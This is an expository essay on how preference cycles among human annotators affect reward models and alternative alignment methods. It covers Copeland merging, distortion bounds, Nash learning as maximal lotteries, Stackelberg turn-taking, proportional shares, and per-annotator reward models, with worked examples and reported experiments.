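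Many datasets fit this description, since most of their pairs have only one label. But the result concerns majorities among the labels, and each label comes from one randomly drawn annotator. When a different annotator labels each pair in the even cycle, as in the earlier example, only a third of the label sets are cyclic. The rest form a ranking, which the reward model reproduces. That ranking agrees with two of the pool's majorities in four ninths of all cases and with only one of them in two ninths of cases. The result therefore explains how a reward model can fit its dataset well, but it does not show that the scores match the wider population's preferences.

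Collecting several labels and merging them by majority vote has a similar effect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note that many developers do this before training, and that the fit then ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Merging discards the size of each majority. In the colour example, this brings the reward model into line with the majorities, because blue beats both rivals and so comes first. In a cycle of three responses, each beats one rival, so their scores are equal however uneven the majorities are, and the 60/40 pool would no longer produce the order A, B, C.

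### Whether summed utilities settle the matter

A utilitarian has a different defence of single scores. If we could measure how much each annotator values each response on a common scale, we could add up these utilities to give each response a total, and ranking by total is always transitive. On this view, the pool does have an order, and a cycle appears only because majority voting counts every preference equally, however strong it is.

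The 60/40 pool supports this reply. Both the average scores and the reward model rank the responses A, B, C. If the annotators' scores measure utility, that ranking is correct by the utilitarian standard, even though it contradicts the 53% majority for C over A. The reply also fits the case of three equal groups with evenly spaced scores, where the average scores are equal and so are the fitted scores.

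Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The two orders can differ if one response matters a great deal to a few people. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, with mostly high-income users. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it, so mentioning it has the higher average utility. But most comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give a lower score to responses that mention it.

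No other way of analysing the same labels can reliably solve this problem, because different utilities can produce the same pooled probability. If everyone prefers A to B by 0.41 points and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, p(A,B) is 0.60. It is also 0.60 if 82% prefer A by one point and 18% prefer B by ten. The average utility is 0.41 points higher for A in the first pool and 0.98 points higher for B in the second. Even unlimited labels would not distinguish the two pools if each annotator judged the pair only once.

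Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this can reduce utility, in a result presented by Halpern, Micha and colleagues. Each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1. An annotator whose utilities for two responses differ by g chooses the one they value more with probability σ(ηg), where η sets how decisive annotators are. A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the data.

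For example, let η be 10. Suppose 95.3% of annotators value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 4.7% value A at 0 and B at 1. The first group chooses almost at random, but it is large enough that A wins 50.03% of comparisons overall, so a reward model fitted to this pair scores A higher. The average utility is about 0.0095 for A and 0.047 for B. Choosing A therefore gives up about four fifths of the available utility, a distortion of about 5.

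Gölz and co-authors prove that when a language model is trained on Bradley–Terry scores without a penalty for departing from its starting point, its worst-case distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in η. They also show that when each annotator supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. Both lower bounds apply when η is large. Some loss of utility is therefore unavoidable with this kind of data, even for methods that don't use a single score. How much the single score adds to that loss is less clear, because the linear and quadratic bounds are far apart.

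The utilitarian reply is a good argument that a sensible order can exist despite a cycle. It is a weaker defence of reward models, because they add up positions in rankings and may miss the order that utilities would give. The reply also requires a common scale for comparing different people's utilities, which pairwise choices do not provide.

Even with such a scale, people might disagree that the sum is the right goal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. They also report that, under some assumptions about how preferences relate to features, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of annotator types in the pool. Developers could then apply their preferred standard, but they would need to record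 which labels came from the same person.

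## What other ways of using the pool do with the same cycle

A single-score reward model turns the even three-way cycle into a tie, or into an order that depends on which pairs annotators compared. To avoid this, developers can train a language model directly on the pairwise probabilities, or learn separate scores for each annotator or type of annotator.

This section uses two earlier pools as test cases. In the even cycle, one third of annotators hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3. In the 60/40 pool, 60% mildly prefer C to B and B to A, while 40% firmly hold the opposite ranking. In this pool, p(A,B) and p(B,C) are about 0.559 and p(C,A) is about 0.528.

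### A lottery that no other policy beats

Munos and co-authors at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The model can represent a cycle because it does not derive its estimates from a score for each response. Developers then train a policy, which is a language model treated as a set of probabilities over responses, to do as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can gain by changing alone.

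Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting point, this solution is a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Kreweras introduced the idea and Fishburn developed it long before language models existed.

For a three-response cycle, the lottery can be worked out by hand. Let x, y and z be the amounts by which p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) exceed 1/2, and let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving A, B and C.

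1. Against an opponent that always gives A, the lottery leads by z when it gives C and trails by x when it gives B, so its average lead is cz − bx. Against B the lead is ax − cy, and against C it is by − az. None of the three may be negative.
2. All three probabilities must be positive. If a were zero, the second condition would force c to be zero, and the first would then force b to be zero too. The same argument works for b and c.
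3. Multiplying the three leads by a, b and c and adding them gives exactly zero, because every term cancels. Since none of the leads is negative, each must be zero.
4. Hence a : b : c = y : z : x.

Each response's probability is therefore proportional to the majority's lead on the pair made up of the other two responses. In the even cycle the leads are equal, so each response gets one third. In the 60/40 pool the lead is 0.059 on the pair without A, 0.028 on the pair without B and 0.059 on the pair without C, so A gets about 0.40, B about 0.20 and C about 0.40.

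B gets the smallest share of the lottery, although both types rank it in the middle and nobody consistently ranks it last. Its share depends on how strongly the pool prefers A or C over the other, and that preference is slight. Against a response picked by coin toss from A and C, B wins only half the time, since it beats C 56% of the time and A 44%. A developer who wanted to spare everyone their least favourite response would always give B, but that aim plays no part in how the lottery sets its probabilities.

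The lottery also ignores how strongly people feel. If the annotators' scores measure utility, always giving A yields an average of 4, while the lottery yields 2.6. In the lottery's defence, the same probabilities could have come from a pool with quite different utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and co-authors that, when annotators are very decisive, a maximal lottery's worst-case distortion is about the lowest any method can achieve with one comparison from each anonymous annotator. The worst-case distortion of an unpenalised reward-based policy is at least about twice as high. This guarantee covers only the worst case. In the earlier example of a majority that barely cared and a small minority with much at stake, the lottery makes the same choice as the reward model and loses just as much utility.

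### When the lottery becomes a single answer

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every rival. Such a response cannot lose to any mixture of its rivals. If there is no Condorcet winner, every response has a rival that beats it, so a policy that always gives the same response loses to a policy that always gives that rival.

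If one response beats every other, the lottery gives it all the probability, so a cycle among the rest makes no difference. In one example, majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, but a fourth beats all three and gets all the probability. If no response beats every other, the lottery includes at least three responses, all from the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. If that group has three members, they all get some probability. In a larger group, some may get none. Liu and colleagues give a case with four responses in which the fourth beats the first with probability 2/3, yet the lottery gives one third to each of the other three and nothing to the fourth, because this mixture beats the fourth with probability 5/9.

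They regard such mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only if there is no Condorcet winner. If 60% of a pool firmly rank A, B, C and 40% rank C, B, A, then A is the Condorcet winner, and the lottery always gives A, the minority's least favourite response.

The switch from mixing to a single answer is also abrupt. If p(C,A) in the 60/40 pool fell from 0.528 to just above 1/2, the lottery would give A and C a probability of about half each. Just below 1/2, A would become the Condorcet winner and get all the probability. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing 0.528 from an even split takes about 1,900 labels on that pair, far more than any preference dataset collects for a single pair. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the switch more gradual, but it also pulls the result towards what the model tended to say before training.

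Sampling error can make the lottery randomize among options when the full pool has a clear winner. In the earlier pool where 52% ranked A, B, C, the lottery should always give A. If it were computed from a three-person panel whose majorities happened to form a cycle, it would give A only a third of the time.

### Answering in turn

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor and colleagues object that a random policy is undesirable where consistency matters. In their alternative, a leader gives a response, then a follower sees it and tries to give one that annotators prefer. The leader learns to choose responses that compare well with the follower's. Because the follower sees the actual response, the leader gains nothing by randomising.

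Without penalties, the leader picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the even cycle, all three worst defeats are equal, so the leader can pick any response, and the follower gives the one that beats it. In the 60/40 pool, A loses to C with probability 0.528, while B and C each lose to a rival with probability 0.559. The leader therefore gives A, the minority's favourite, and the follower replies with C, the majority's favourite.

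Pásztor and colleagues then suppose that a user keeps asking until their own favourite appears. In the even cycle, independent draws from the lottery produce it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. Choosing a leader at random and then using the follower repeatedly raises these figures to 67% and 100%, but preventing the lottery from repeating an answer would do the same. The leader and follower have a clearer advantage in the 60/40 pool, where their first two answers include both types' favourites, while two independent draws from the lottery would include a given type's favourite 64% of the time.

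Their first experiment compared the approaches on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They estimated the pairwise preferences from HelpSteer2, a dataset with 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, and trained each version for 1,000 steps. They then used a preference model to judge the answers.

| Version | Average preference over the original model | Average preference over the reward-trained model |
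|---|---|---|
| Trained on a reward | 59% | – |
| Nash learning | 72% | 61% |
| Stackelberg leader | 73% | 61% |
| Stackelberg follower | 80% | 66% |

The leader and the Nash version were nearly even (50.3% to 49.7%), while the follower was preferred to the Nash version 59% of the time. These results favour training on pairwise preferences, but a model did the judging, and the Nash and Stackelberg methods directly optimise this kind of judgment. Pásztor and colleagues also picked the best of 45 settings for the Nash version, 27 for Stackelberg and only 9 for the reward-trained version, which could account for part of the gap.

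The follower's answers were preferred to the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons. This may be because the follower moves around preference cycles, or because it improves weak first drafts. Training mattered in either case, because the Nash version showed no gain when asked to improve its own answer (49%).

A larger test used feedback from a 70-billion-parameter judge to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. The follower was less accurate at following checkable instructions (62%) than the starting model (67%) or the leader (72%). The test had no Nash version, so it cannot separate the benefit of taking turns from that of pairwise training.

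All these methods take more computation than scoring. Ranking 100 responses takes 100 scores from a reward model, but comparing every pair with a preference model takes 4,950 judgments. Nash training also needs responses from an opponent, and the follower adds a second generation to each answer. Pásztor and colleagues call the Nash solution independent of the dataset, which is true if the preference probabilities are known. But if annotators never compare A with C, the preference model's value for p(A,C) is a guess, and that guess determines whether there is a cycle. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a representative preference model, which may be hard to obtain for open-ended prompts.

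### Shares in proportion to first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise probabilities give only an upper limit on that share. An annotator who ranks B first chooses it in every comparison, so the share of such annotators cannot exceed B's lowest pairwise probability. Their method sets each response's probability to its upper limit divided by the sum of all the limits.

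In the even cycle, each ceiling is 1/3. The three ceilings add up to 1, so each response must be the first choice of one third of the annotators, and the method gives each a probability of 1/3. In an uneven cycle, the method and the maximal lottery can give different probabilities.

| Pool | Maximal lottery (A, B, C) | Leader, then follower | Proportional method (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even cycle | 33%, 33%, 33% | any, then the one that beats it | 33%, 33%, 33% |
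| 45% ABC, 30% BCA, 25% CAB | 50%, 10%, 40% | A, then C | 45%, 30%, 25% |
| 60/40 pool | 40%, 20%, 40% | A, then C | 34.8%, 32.6%, 32.6% |

In the second pool, 30% of the annotators rank B first, but the lottery gives B a probability of only 10% because the annotators are almost evenly split between A and C. The proportional method gives each option a probability equal to its share of first choices.

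It does much worse on the 60/40 pool, where it gives B almost a third of the probability even though neither type's settled favourite is B. The ceilings there are 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44, which leaves plenty of room for error. Two pools of exact rankers with the same rounded pairwise probabilities (0.56, 0.56 and 0.53) show how much room:

| | ABC | CBA | BCA | CAB | BAC | B ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
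| First pool | 47% | 35% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 9% |
| Second pool | 12% | 0 | 9% | 44% | 35% | 44% |

No method that uses only the pairwise probabilities can give B 9% in one pool and 44% in the other. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in every pool, which is a tenth of that share when there are 20 responses.

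The test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each of the 50 trials drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and measured how often a policy's choice would beat a film picked at random, and how much of its proportional share the worst-served group got.

The reward-based and Nash policies won 78% and 77% of comparisons but gave the worst-served group nothing. The proportional method won 60% of comparisons and gave that group 49% of its share. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under the reward-based policy, 1 point under the Nash policy and less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method that favours popular films somewhat more.

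The gains were smaller with language models. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about favourite colours, using 1,000 simulated annotators. The worst-served group got about 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate against the original model fell from 86% under DPO to 62%. On a general dataset of 52,000 prompts, where GPT-4.1 simulated groups that prefer different styles, the worst-served group's portion of its share rose from 38% to 50%, and the win rate hardly changed. They estimate that the method needs about as much computation as ordinary reward-model training and more than DPO.

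Proportionality conflicts with majority rule by design. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, a Condorcet-consistent method always gives A, while a proportional one must sometimes give B. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the response with the highest ceiling. At the setting's extreme, the method picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, as the Stackelberg leader does.

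Near-copies pose another problem for the proportional method. Adding an exact copy of B to the even cycle gives four responses with a ceiling of 1/3 each, so B and its copy together get half the probability. The maximal lottery would still give the pair one third, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery too.

### Learning who holds which ranking

The two pools in the last table differ in ways that matter to a developer, who can tell them apart with two comparisons per person but not with one anonymous comparison per person. An exact ranker who chooses A over B and B over C must hold the ranking ABC, so the share of people who make both choices is the share who hold that ranking. Of those who choose A over B, 84% also choose B over C in the first pool, compared with 21% in the second. The developer can find the shares of all six rankings by asking different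 people about different combinations of two pairs.

Annotators who don't always give the same answer complicate this. In the 60/40 pool, a member of the mild majority makes both of those choices by chance about 7% of the time, and would then appear to have the opposite ranking. Asking the same person a question more than once, as in the choice experiments, helps separate chance variation from a settled preference. With more than three responses, two comparisons no longer determine a whole ranking, so the general results need further assumptions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues credit the result for noisy annotators to Chidambaram and co-authors, who assume that preferences depend linearly on known features of the responses.

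Asking annotators to choose the best of three responses also works. Halpern, Micha and colleagues cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in which such choices identify the pool almost completely under suitable conditions. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that rankings of three or more responses are necessary when annotators differ. That claim is too strong if annotators can answer more than one linked question, as the example with exact rankers shows.

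If the data record which annotator gave each answer, developers can fit several sets of scores. Some methods sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. Others give each annotator their own scores, built from shared parts. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the second approach. It learns a small set of basic reward functions and models each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. Adding a new person requires estimating only their weights, and the paper cites an earlier study in which ten comparisons were enough. Most annotators in the Community Alignment dataset completed more than ten conversations, so this is a realistic amount of data.

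In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and co-authors fit a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the pooled probabilities, without grouping people. Three equally weighted models with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would reproduce the even cycle exactly. Very different sets of models would match the 60/40 pool equally well, as the two pools in the table do. The fitted models need not correspond to real groups, a problem that also affects the mixtures fitted to language models' choices.

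Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional approach keeps one model but gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign that annotators disagree, but it does not show who disagrees with whom. If the scores of different responses vary independently, the model cannot reproduce the even cycle, because the cycle's 2/3 probabilities exceed 0.618, the ceiling for independent values. If the scores are also normally distributed, the model cannot produce any cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

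### Choosing for everyone

Separating the types gives each one an ordinary set of scores, with no cycle, but does not settle which response to give when the types disagree. In Freedman's system, a jury of personal reward models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. A jury with equal numbers of ABC, BCA and CAB ties under all four rules she considers. Each response has the same number of first places and the same Borda score. The jury's majority votes between pairs of responses still form a cycle, so each response also has one majority win. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first places, any of the three can win depending on which is removed first.

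In the 60/40 pool, by contrast, C wins under all four rules if each juror casts a full vote, because 60% of them rank C, B, A. If the developer adds up the jurors' scores instead, A wins. Which method is better depends on why the firm minority has larger score gaps. If those people care more, adding the scores takes account of that, but if they only make fewer mistakes, it rewards them for being careful. The developer cannot tell which is true from comparisons alone, even knowing who made each one.

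Freedman demonstrated the system with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral views she specified in advance. Both the makeup of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially, but the simulation gives little evidence of how well the method would recover the views of actual people. The method also requires generating a varied set of candidates for each prompt and having every juror rank them.

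She defends the extra step on the grounds that people can inspect and change an explicit vote, whereas they can't see how a pooled reward model resolves the same disagreement. This is a good argument for the 60/40 pool, where the rules conflict for a reason people can debate. In an even cycle, the vote produces no majority to act on, so someone still has to break the tie.

### A random answer for someone who sees only one

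The obvious way to break the tie is to choose at random, as the maximal lottery does. In the even cycle, this gives each group an equal chance of getting its first, second or third choice. Always choosing A would give the ABC group its first choice and the BCA group its last choice every time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues add that, over many conversations, sampling from several policies keeps a language model from repeating the same few popular answers.

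A user who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that other users get different ones. Whichever response comes up, two thirds of the pool would have preferred a particular alternative, because the lottery's guarantee covers only its average performance. Two people who compare answers may find that they got conflicting advice.

One reply is that a fixed answer does not avoid the problem, because it gives everyone the same side of the dispute and leaves users who would have preferred another side no better informed. Language models also commonly draw their answers at random, so the same question can already produce different replies. Randomising is therefore reasonable for a poem or a choice between writing styles, where any of the disputed answers would do.

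Drawing lots is much harder to defend when one answer is right. A cycle among answers to a medical or factual question may come from annotators' mistakes, and a random choice would give some users a wrong answer just because those mistakes formed a cycle. Nothing in the preference model distinguishes such a cycle from one caused by a dispute about values.

Developers don't have to hide the lottery when a dispute is about values. Halpern, Micha and colleagues list other uses for a set of separate reward models, including showing several responses side by side, writing a statement that most groups could accept, and choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preference. Each requires more from the user or the developer. In the even cycle, a user who sees A, B and C together can pick their favourite, so no majority has to decide for them. This doesn't work when the system must make one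 choice for everyone, such as a single moderation rule for an online community.
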